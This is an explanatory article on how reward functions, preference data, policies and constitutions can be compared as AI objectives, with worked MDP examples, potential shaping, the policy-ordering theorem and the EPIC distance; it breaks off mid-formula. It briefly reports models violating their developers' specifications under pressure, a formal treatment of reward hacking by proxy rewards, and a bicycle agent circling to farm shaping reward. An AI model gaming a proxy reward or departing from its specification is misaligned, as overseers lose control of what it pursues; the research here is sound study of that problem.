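# Comparing objectives written as rewards, preferences, policies, value functions and constitutions

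## What does it take to compare objectives written in different forms?

In AI alignment research, an objective is whatever ranks an agent's possible ways of behaving as better or worse. Researchers write objectives in several forms. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes. A set of preference comparisons records which behaviour in each pair somebody judged better. A constitution, also called a model specification, describes in prose how a system should behave. A policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, can also count as a statement of an objective, if one asks what the agent acts as though it wanted. People who train AI systems need to compare these forms to find out whether the goal they wrote down, the goal expressed in their data and the goal their system now acts on are the same, and if not, how much they differ.

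Training one chatbot can involve preferences, a reward function, a policy and a constitution. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a three-part system. Developers collect human comparisons between responses to the same prompt, fit a reward model that gives the preferred response the higher score, and then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The comparisons are a list of ordered pairs. The reward model is a function r(x, y) from a prompt x and a response y to a number. The policy, which is the language model itself, is a probability distribution over responses. The constitution, if the developer has published one, is an essay. The developer may intend all four to state one goal, but they are different kinds of object, so subtracting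 one from another can't measure how they differ.

There is good evidence that a model's behavior can differ from the goals in its developer's document. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured three-way consistency, which is how often a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document when the same model also acts as the judge. Anthropic's model passed 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. *BMMS* (2026), an audit, put models under pressure to break the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's GPT-4o violated them at a rate of 41.5% and its much newer GPT-5.5 at 31.7%, while two models whose developers had no part in writing the document violated them at rates of 22.0% and 23.2%. OpenAI treats the document as a target that its models may miss, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the company's suite for measuring how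 well its models follow it.

To get such numbers, auditors first turn the text into pass-or-fail tests. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. Ahmed and colleagues generated 20 test prompts for each statement in a document and had a language model judge each response true or false. These verdicts can miss a statement's purpose. Under one Model Spec statement, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm, but also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR failed the test because of the narrow wording, although CPR does prevent imminent harm. Ahmed and colleagues regard the resulting scores as artificially low.

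Comparing objectives written in different forms requires converting one or both into a shared form, and the comparison is only as good as the conversion. We can say exactly what information a conversion loses only in a setting where the forms are precisely defined.

### The environment and what an agent can earn in it

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. An MDP also has a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each step from state s by action a to state s′, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes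 later rewards count for less. R and γ together define what the agent should pursue, and the other parts make up the environment.

An environment small enough to work out by hand will serve as an example. It has two states, A and B. At every step the agent chooses freely which of the two to be in next, and it starts in A. Let γ = 0.5. Only four transitions exist, AA, AB, BA and BB, so a reward function is a list of four numbers in that order. Here are three of them:

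- R1 = (0, 1, 0, 1) pays 1 for every step that ends in B.
- R2 = (0, 2, −2, 0) pays 2 for moving into B and charges 2 for moving out.
- R3 = (0, 1, 0, 0) pays 1 for every move from A to B and nothing for anything else.

A trajectory is an endless path through the environment, and its return G is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

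An agent that moves to B and stays there earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under R1. An agent that alternates between the states earns 1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 + … = 4/3. Under R2, the alternating agent receives rewards of 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on, and their discounted sum is also 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 + … = 4/3.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Since policies and environments can both involve chance, a policy yields a distribution of trajectories, and its score J(π) is the expected return over that distribution. Two finer-grained quantities go with it. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from s when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

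Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the average runs over the possible next states s′. A star marks the versions that belong to an optimal policy, one that takes only the best actions in every state, so V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) among the actions available in s. Under R1 the best plan from either state is to head for B, and V\* is 2 in both. Under R2 V\*(A) is again 2, but V\*(B) is 0, because an agent already in B has missed the payment for entering and can do no better than sit still.

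Many papers let reward depend only on the state s and the action a. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets it depend on the next state s′ as well. Averaging over s′ always gives a reward that depends only on s and a, but that reward is equivalent to the original only under the transition probabilities used for the averaging. A comparison across several environments therefore needs the reward that includes s′.

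Finally, J ranks all policies from worst to best, with ties where two score the same. This ranking is the policy ordering.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

J looks like a complicated function of the policy, since it averages over infinitely many endless paths. A change of description makes it simple. The occupancy measure η of a policy lists, for every transition, how often the policy makes it, with later occasions discounted:

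η(s, a, s′) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(the step at time t is s, a, s′)

To compute J one can add up expected rewards time step by time step. One can equally go transition by transition, multiplying the reward of each transition by its total discounted frequency. The two sums contain the same terms in a different order, so

J(π) = η·R

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Skalse and Abate point out what this achieves. The calculation falls into two steps, of which the first, from policy to η, does not involve the reward at all, and the second is linear. In the example it gives the following.

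| Policy | η over (AA, AB, BA, BB) | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | Return under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternate | (0, 4/3, 2/3, 0) | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | (3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The entries of each η add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here. Some papers, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), rescale them to add up to 1, which makes no substantive difference.

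In this description a policy is a point, a reward is a direction, and the return measures how far the point lies along that direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the points of all policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents. Every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The polytope's dimension is the number of states multiplied by one less than the number of actions. The example has two states and two actions, so its polytope is two-dimensional. It is a triangle with the first three rows of the table as its corners. There are four deterministic policies, but two never leave A and so share a corner. The coin-tossing policy lies inside the triangle.

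Much follows from the picture. A linear function that takes the same values as another at the corners takes the same values everywhere, so R1 and R2, which look quite different as lists of numbers, give every policy the same return. R3 points elsewhere: its best corner is the alternating policy, and an agent that moves to B and stays falls short of the best by 1/3. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* calls this shortfall the suboptimality gap, and a point is optimal exactly when its gap is zero. The search for an optimal policy becomes a linear programme, that is, the search for the point of a polytope that lies furthest in a given direction. One can then read the policy back off the winning point. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the probability of an action in a state is the frequency of that state and action divided by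 the frequency of the state:

π(a | s) = η(s, a) / (sum of η(s, a′) over all actions a′)

The division fails when a state's frequency is zero. We can't tell from the point (2, 0, 0, 0) what the agent would do in B, because it never gets there. So even this mild conversion loses the policy's behaviour in states it never reaches. This doesn't affect J, which gives those states no weight, but it would matter to someone who planned to start the same agent in B.

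Whatever its notation, an objective ranks policies from better to worse, so two objectives can be compared by how they order the same set of policies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms this way, defining an objective specification as anything that ranks all the policies of an environment consistently, with ties allowed. One of the formalisms is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. An objective in this notation is a formula such as "eventually, a move from A to B", and a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory makes the formula true. In the example, staying in A scores 0 and the other three policies in the table all score 1. R1 does not rank those three equally. Comparing the orderings therefore shows exactly where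 the formula and R1 disagree, even though they have no symbols in common. No reward function reproduces the formula's ordering.

Subramani and colleagues compare how objectives rank all the policies, not just which one they rank best, because training often fails to find the best policy. An agent that stops short of the optimum is guided by how the objective ranks mediocre policies. The reward (0.8, 1, 0, 1) has the same optimal policy as R1, which is to move to B and stay there. But it gives 1.6 for staying in A and 4/3 for alternating, while R1 gives 0 and 4/3. If an agent never quite learned to settle in B, the first reward would push it towards staying in A, and R1 would push it towards alternating.

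Even when both objectives are reward functions, it is better to compare how they rank policies than to subtract one from the other, because subtraction measures the wrong thing. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that multiplying a reward by a large enough constant moves it any distance away without changing how it ranks policies, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite order. In the example, R1 is closer in straight-line distance to R3 (1) than to R2 (about 2.4). *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* describes the goal as a distance that is small if and only if the two specifications are similar in some relevant and informative sense.

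A policy ordering, however, depends on the environment as well as the objective, so a claim that two objectives agree has to name the environment. Suppose that the agent in the example could never leave B once it arrived. Every policy would then earn exactly twice as much under R1 as under R3, so the two rewards would rank all policies the same way. In the original environment, where the agent can alternate, the best policy under R1 differs from the best policy under R3.

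### What a conversion keeps and discards

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a conversion as any function f that takes a reward function and returns something else, such as its optimal policies, its Q-function, its policy ordering, or the choices that a person with that reward would make between pairs of trajectories. Such a function sorts all reward functions into groups, with two rewards R and R′ in the same group when f(R) = f(R′). The paper calls this grouping the invariance partition of f. It describes exactly what information the conversion loses, because someone who has only the output can tell which group the original reward came from but not which member of the group it was.

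How the rewards are grouped depends on the conversion f. If f returns the set of optimal policies, R1, R2 and (0.8, 1, 0, 1) fall into one group and R3 into another. If f returns the policy ordering instead, R1 and R2 stay together, but (0.8, 1, 0, 1) is no longer grouped with them. At the extremes, a conversion that returns the reward unchanged puts every reward in its own group, and one that returns the same output for every reward puts them all in one group.

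This gives a way to compare conversions. A conversion f is no more ambiguous than a conversion g, written f ≤ g, when any two rewards that f fails to separate are also rewards that g fails to separate:

if f(R) = f(R′), then g(R) = g(R′), for all R and R′

If f ≤ g holds and g ≤ f does not, f is strictly less ambiguous than g. For example, the policy ordering is strictly less ambiguous than the set of optimal policies. Rewards that rank all policies the same way must have the same optimal policies. The reverse is false, since R1 and (0.8, 1, 0, 1) have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently.

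The most useful result in the framework is that anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f. Suppose g first computes f(R) and then applies a function h to the output. If f(R) = f(R′), then h receives the same input in both cases and must return the same output, so g(R) = g(R′), and hence f ≤ g. For example, somebody who has only the optimal policy for R1 can sample a million trajectories from it, train an imitator on them and fit a new reward to the imitator, but all of these would have come out the same if the original reward had been R2 or (0.8, 1, 0, 1). Skalse and Abate conclude that if a Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, then so is everything derived from it. This includes V\*, which consists of the largest entry of Q\* in each state and is therefore at least as ambiguous as Q\*.

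Information lost in a conversion can be recovered only from a second source that loses different information. The order is partial, and some pairs of conversions are incomparable, meaning that each separates rewards that the other merges. V\* and the set of optimal policies are such a pair. R1 and R2 have the same optimal policy but different V\*. R1 and (1, 0, 0, 1) have the same V\*, 2 in both states, but different optimal policies, since under (1, 0, 0, 1) an agent that starts in A should stay there. Skalse and colleagues prove that two incomparable sources taken together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. In the example, V\* and the optimal policies together distinguish R1 from R2 and from (1, 0, 0, 1), but not from (0.8, 1, 0, 1). Skalse and colleagues add that within a single fixed environment, most of the sources used in practice appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity,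 so combining them may gain little. Data from several environments look more promising.

Losing information is not always a problem, and the same relation ≤ shows when it is. Suppose a learning algorithm tries to recover a true reward R\* from data, and the data source is a conversion f, so that the algorithm sees f(R\*). With unlimited data and no mistakes, it will settle on some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*), but the data cannot distinguish R\* from the other rewards that satisfy this equation. Let g be the use somebody will make of the result, such as computing an optimal policy. The ambiguity does not affect that use exactly when f ≤ g, because then every reward the algorithm could have settled on leads to the same outcome. For example, comparisons between trajectories may not determine the reward, but a developer who only wants the optimal policy just needs all the rewards that fit the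 comparisons to have the same one.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how to calculate how much better one policy is than another under an agent's reward without knowing that reward. Under the paper's model of noisy choice, many rewards fit the agent's behaviour, but switching from one to another changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. The logarithm of the observed action probabilities is one of these rewards, so an analyst can use it in place of the true reward to compare policies, provided the transition probabilities and the discount rate stay the same.

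The relation ≤ can establish that g loses more than f, but not whether f loses a little or a great deal. To measure the amount, Skalse and Abate add the diameter of a group, which is the greatest distance between any two rewards in it. The largest diameter among all the groups measures the worst-case ambiguity of a conversion, and the smallest measures the best case. Both figures depend on having a sensible distance between rewards. They also don't replace the partition, because a conversion whose groups have small diameters may still merge two rewards that a conversion with larger diameters keeps apart.

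Constitutions fit this framework less well. It starts from reward functions and covers what can be computed from them, and it assumes that a conversion is a function, with one output for each input. Prose does not come with such a function. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied short lists of principles meant to reproduce a set of human choices between pairs of responses. They kept the principles fixed and changed the procedure that applied them, from a language model acting as judge to a majority vote. The two procedures picked the same response only 73% of the time. Votes from different language models also agreed 73% of the time, and votes from the same model 81%. A list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them when they conflict, so whoever or whatever applies the list has to decide. The conversion from a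 constitution to preferences therefore depends on both the text and its executor, and Clifford and colleagues recommend evaluating the two together.

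## When do two reward functions express the same objective?

R1 and R2 assign different numbers but rank all policies the same way. Whether they express the same objective depends on what must match. A developer who will train an agent to the optimum in one known environment needs only the optimal policies to match. If training may stop before the optimum, the whole policy ordering should match. If the agent will later work in other environments, the match must hold in every environment it might encounter. Each requirement allows a specific set of changes to the reward, and a few transformations describe all three sets.

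### Scaling and shifting

The simplest change that preserves the objective is to multiply the reward by a positive constant c. Every return becomes c times as large, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ranking, and zero would make all policies tie.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step doesn't change the objective in an environment that never ends, because it shifts every trajectory's discounted return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). If episodes can end, it can change the objective, because the agent receives the constant more times in a longer episode. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal and the episode ends. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, the agent instead gains 1 for each step it delays reaching the goal.

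### Potential shaping

Developers often add extra reward to guide an agent towards a distant goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper give an example of one that changes it. A bicycle loses 1 for each move and wins 100 at the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, one move forward and one move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, repeating them forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

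The cure is to charge the agent on the way back what it earned on the way out. Choose a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. It is also how R2 comes from R1. With γ = 0.5, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2, the four transitions give

- AA: 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0
- AB: 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2
- BA: 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2
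- BB: 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0

which is R2 = (0, 2, −2, 0).

To see that shaping never changes the policy ordering, add up the extra terms along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, and so on down the line. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. There are finitely many states, so Φ is bounded, and γⁿ shrinks to zero. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does along the way. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the expected return of every policy falls by the same amount. V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), which is why V\*(B) is 2 under R1 and 0 under R2. (For a language model the prompt is the starting state, so adding a number that depends only on the prompt leaves the ranking of responses alone.)

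Skalse and Abate point out that adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1). However, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that when episodes have a fixed end, the potential of the terminal states must be zero. A nonzero constant potential breaks that rule, which is the formal reason shifting the reward can change the objective when episodes end.

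The proof doesn't use transition probabilities, so shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same states and discount rate. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Porteus established a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to suboptimal policies.

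Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from each state in the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. The argument comes from expected-utility theory, where two utility functions that rank all lotteries in the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Changing the return from each state by a constant is equivalent to shaping the reward with a potential.

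### Successor redistribution

Within a single environment, more changes to the reward preserve the objective. Expected return depends on R(s, a, s′) only through its average over the next state s′, so moving reward between possible next states changes nothing as long as the average for each state and action stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution; a plainer name is successor redistribution. It also allows any change to the reward for impossible transitions.

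Suppose the ground in the example is slippery, so that an attempt to move from A to B succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.8 per attempt. A reward of 0 for success and 4 for failure also averages 0.8, so every policy has the same expected return under both, even though the second rewards only slipping.

Once the ground dries and every attempt succeeds, an attempt receives 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. In fact, for any number L, a reward of L for success and 4 − 4L for failure averages 0.8 on slippery ground and L on dry ground. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, redistributing the reward without changing its average in the old environment can give it any average in the new one. A tiny change is enough in principle, but the rewards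 must then be extreme. If the chance of success rises only from 0.8 to 0.81, then turning the average from 0.8 into −0.8 takes a reward of −31.2 for success and 128.8 for failure. Bounding the size of the rewards can therefore limit the damage from a small change.

Even if we allow only rewards of the form R(s, a), whether two rewards are equivalent still depends on the environment. Successor redistribution disappears, because the reward no longer depends on the next state. But Skalse and Abate observe that shaping now takes the form R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and that the expectation uses the transition probabilities.

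### Changes that keep only the best policies

If only the optimal policies have to survive, the reward can change much more. Pick any function ψ of the state to serve as the new optimal value function. Then choose any R′ that satisfies

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. By the Bellman equation, ψ is then the optimal value function of R′, and the optimal actions are the same as before. Skalse and colleagues call this an optimality-preserving transformation, and they prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in an environment exactly when one of these transformations connects them.

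For R1, if ψ is 2 in both states, the condition becomes R′ + 1 ≤ 2. The optimal moves, AB and BB, must earn exactly 1, while AA and BA may earn anything less than 1. Both (0.8, 1, 0, 1) and (−1000, 1, 0.99, 1) satisfy this.

This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, partly because the environment here is fixed and partly because their bonus must preserve the optimal policies whatever the original reward was. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, even in one environment, a bonus F that preserves the optimal policies of every reward must also preserve the whole policy ordering of every reward. Under the zero reward all policies are optimal, so they must all be optimal under F alone. F therefore gives every policy the same return, and adding it cannot change any ranking.

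The bonus (0.8, 0, 0, 0) fails this test. It doesn't change the optimal policy of R1, but adding it to the reward (0.5, 1, 0, 1) raises the return for staying in A from 1 to 2.6, which is more than the return of 2 for moving to B and staying there. So an optimality-preserving transformation that isn't made up of positive scaling, shaping and redistribution has to be chosen for a particular reward, and whoever applies it must already know something about which actions are best.

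### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment, two rewards produce the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution.

Counting dimensions shows why the list is complete. A reward function has |S||A||S| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. After redistribution, only the |S||A| averages matter. Shaping removes one more dimension for each state, which leaves |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1). This is also the dimension of the polytope of policies.

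Now suppose that two rewards rank all policies the same way. Their returns are linear functions on the polytope that have the same level surfaces and increase in the same direction. One return is therefore a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. After rescaling, the two rewards differ by a reward function that gives every policy the same return. These differences form a space of dimension |S||A||S| − |S|(|A| − 1). Shaping and redistribution together span a space of the same dimension, so they account for every such difference.

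The eight reward entries in the running example, four of them for transitions that cannot happen, reduce to two numbers. We can take the first to be how much more the agent earns by moving to B and staying there than by staying in A, and the second to be how much more it earns by alternating between A and B than by staying in A. The pair is (2, 4/3) for R1 and R2, (1, 4/3) for R3, and (0.4, −4/15) for (0.8, 1, 0, 1). Positive scaling multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so only the direction of the pair matters to the objective. The rewards with the same policy ordering as R1 are those whose pairs point in the same direction, while its optimal policy is shared by every reward whose first number is positive and larger than the second.

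### Rewards that never disagree

A developer seldom has the true objective as a reward function and usually trains on a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards unhackable if they never strictly rank two policies in opposite orders. They prove that if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, either both order the policies the same way or at least one gives every policy the same value. So over this set, a proxy that ties two policies the true reward distinguishes must also reverse the true ranking of some other pair, unless it ties all policies.

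If two rewards point in different directions, some step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. From any point inside the polytope, a small enough version of that step leads to another policy, so the two rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders. For example, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0.99) gives slightly less than R1 for staying in B, but both rank the deterministic policies in the same order. They disagree about whether alternating is better than a policy that leaves A with probability 0.501 at each step and never leaves B. Alternating has a return of 1.333 under both rewards, while the other policy has a return of 1.335 under R1 and 1.328 under the second reward.

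Whether a proxy conflicts with the true reward can depend on whether policies can be random. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy ranks a half chance of a clean attic above the certainty of a clean kitchen, while the true reward ranks the kitchen higher. The theorem still holds for the policies within any fixed margin of the optimum, and for policies that are almost deterministic, because each set contains policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

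For a finite set of policies, by contrast, a proxy that is neither equivalent nor indifferent always exists, provided the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to the original theorem. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into one that disagrees with it and stopping at the first tie. For example, as R1 changes into R3, the reward for staying in B falls from 1 to 0. At 1/3, moving to B and staying there earns the same as alternating, and no two deterministic policies have swapped places in the ranking.

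So, over all stochastic policies, a useful proxy must rank some pair of policies differently from the true objective, unless the two are the same objective. I would not read this as a prediction of harm, and neither do Skalse, Howe and colleagues, who call their definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as a test of which proxies are reasonable for the same reason. In the example with 0.99, choosing the wrong policy of the pair lowers the true reward by less than 0.002 out of a possible 2.

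There are at least two ways to relax the requirement. One is to ignore disagreements that cause a loss below some threshold, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues suggest. Another is to require agreement only on a list of policies that matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. A threshold makes closeness a matter of degree, and measuring it requires a distance between equivalence classes.

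### When the lost information matters

All of these equivalences discard the unit of reward. The policy ordering preserves relative strength of preference because it includes random policies. For example, under R1, a two-thirds chance of moving to B and staying there, and otherwise staying in A, is worth exactly as much as alternating for certain. Equivalence of optimal policies discards relative strength too. The unit matters when someone adds two rewards together or subtracts a penalty from a reward. In RLHF, doubling every score from the reward model has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so two reward models with identical policy orderings can produce different chatbots.

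Shaping changes the timing of reward, which matters to an agent that is still learning but not to one that has already found the optimum. Shaping R1 with Φ = 2 in both states gives (−1, 0, −1, 0), so every wrong move immediately receives −1 and every right move receives 0. Ng and colleagues found that well-chosen potentials can cut learning time substantially. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. Equivalent rewards can therefore have the same effect as different initial Q-values, and may produce different agents if training ends early.

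Two rewards that rank policies identically at one discount rate can rank them differently at another. Shaping R1 with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 at γ = 0.5 gives (0, 6, −10, −4), which ranks all policies exactly as R1 does at that discount rate. At γ = 0.9, the same shaped reward completely reverses R1's ordering. Moving to B and staying there earns 10 under R1 and −30 under the shaped reward, alternating earns about 5.3 and −15.8, and staying in A earns 0 under both.

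Two rewards that agree on the best policy in one environment can also disagree in another. If the agent could no longer stay in B for two steps in a row, the best policy under R1 would be to alternate between A and B, while under (0.8, 1, 0, 1) it would be to stay in A. Even a single reward can rank policies differently when the environment changes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares one reward under two sets of transition probabilities, such as a simulator's and reality's. It finds that, over large sets of policies, the two rankings will put some pair of policies in opposite orders unless the rankings are identical or one of them gives every policy the same value. As with proxies, the disagreement may be small, and the paper derives a planning horizon within which it stays below a chosen tolerance.

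## How can the distance between two reward functions be measured?

The equivalence theorems establish whether two rewards express the same objective, but not whether a learned reward is slightly or badly wrong. The usual way to find out is to train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one, if a true one is available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user ranks three destinations from best to worst, and the learned reward swaps the lower two. The agent still goes to the best one and passes the test, but if that destination later closes, it goes to the worst. A distance computed directly from the two rewards would avoid these problems, if it measured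 the right thing.

### Why the simplest distances fail

Straight-line distance fails because it puts R1 closer to R3 than to R2, even though R1 and R2 are equivalent. Dividing each reward by its length removes the effect of scale but not of potential shaping, so R1 is still closer to R3 (an angle of 45°) than to R2 (60°).

One might instead search each equivalence class for the members that lie closest together. That gives a distance of zero for every pair, because positive scaling can shrink both rewards towards the zero reward. Gleave and colleagues tried holding one reward fixed and dividing the smallest distance by that reward's distance from the nearest reward equivalent to zero. The result need not be symmetric. In one of their examples, the distance is 1/2 from the first reward to the second and 1 in the other direction.

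Another candidate is the correlation between the returns that the two rewards give to a sample of trajectories. This works if every trajectory starts in the same state, since potential shaping then shifts all the returns equally. It fails with several starting states, because an enormous potential on one of them makes the returns depend almost entirely on where the trajectory began. Any two rewards then look alike if that potential has the same sign under both, and opposed if the signs differ.

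What remains is canonicalisation: replace each reward with a standard member of its class, and compare the replacements.

### EPIC

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed. It removes shaping by a formula and scale by a correlation. The formula needs a distribution over states and a distribution over actions, which the user chooses. Draw two states X and Y and an action U independently from them. The canonical reward is

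C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, U, Y)] − E[R(s, U, Y)] − γE[R(X, U, Y)]

Write m(s) for E[R(s, U, Y)], the average reward for a random step out of s, and m̄ for the average of m over all states. Then the formula becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

so the correction is itself a potential shaping, with m as the potential, plus a constant. To see what each term cancels, shape R with some Φ. The reward for the step changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and m(s) changes by −Φ(s) plus a constant. Subtracting m(s) therefore puts back the Φ(s) that shaping took away, and adding γm(s′) takes away the γΦ(s′) that shaping added. The last term, γm̄, removes the leftover constants. C(R) is thus the same before and after shaping.

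The random step from s to Y may be physically impossible, and the formula uses its reward all the same. In the running example, let each reward depend only on the two states of a step, and let all distributions be uniform. For R1, m is 1/2 in both states, so the correction subtracts 1/2 everywhere. For R2, m(A) = 1, m(B) = −1 and m̄ = 0. For R3, m(A) = 1/2, m(B) = 0 and m̄ = 1/4. Over AA, AB, BA and BB, the canonical rewards are

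- R1: (−1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2)
- R2: (−1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2)
- R3: (−3/8, 3/8, 1/8, −1/8)

R1 and R2 now have the same canonical version. If R2 had also been three times as large, its canonical version would have been three times as large too, so EPIC needs a second step.

That step draws transitions from a coverage distribution, again chosen by the user, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across them. Multiplying either reward by a positive number leaves ρ unchanged. The distance is

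D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. In the example, D is 0 between R1 and R2. The correlation between R1 and R3 is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so D ≈ 0.53 between them.

EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and may be zero between different rewards. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward takes a lot of effort to query, as when people must supply it. A benchmark's builders can build a proxy once, within ε of the true reward, and measure every later candidate against the proxy. Each candidate's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the proxy plus ε.

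The distance depends on the choice of distributions. If they leave out a state, the rewards there have no effect on the distance. If they concentrate on a few transitions, an error in the reward for one of these distorts the canonical form of many others. Gleave and colleagues show that changing the reward for a single step by λ changes the correction by as much as λ(1 + γp)qp′, where p, q and p′ are the probabilities of the step's first state, its action and its next state. With uniform distributions, this maximum is 0.31λ in the example and would be far smaller in a larger environment.

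### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Regret is the return an agent loses under one objective by optimising another. If R1 is the true goal and an agent optimises R3, it alternates between A and B and earns 4/3 under R1 instead of 2, so its regret is 2/3. Returns under R1 range from 0 to 2, and dividing the regret by this range gives a normalised regret of 1/3.

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret from above. Let π be optimal for the true reward R, and π′ for a proxy R′. Then

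J(π) − J(π′) ≤ 16K‖R‖D(R, R′)/(1 − γ)

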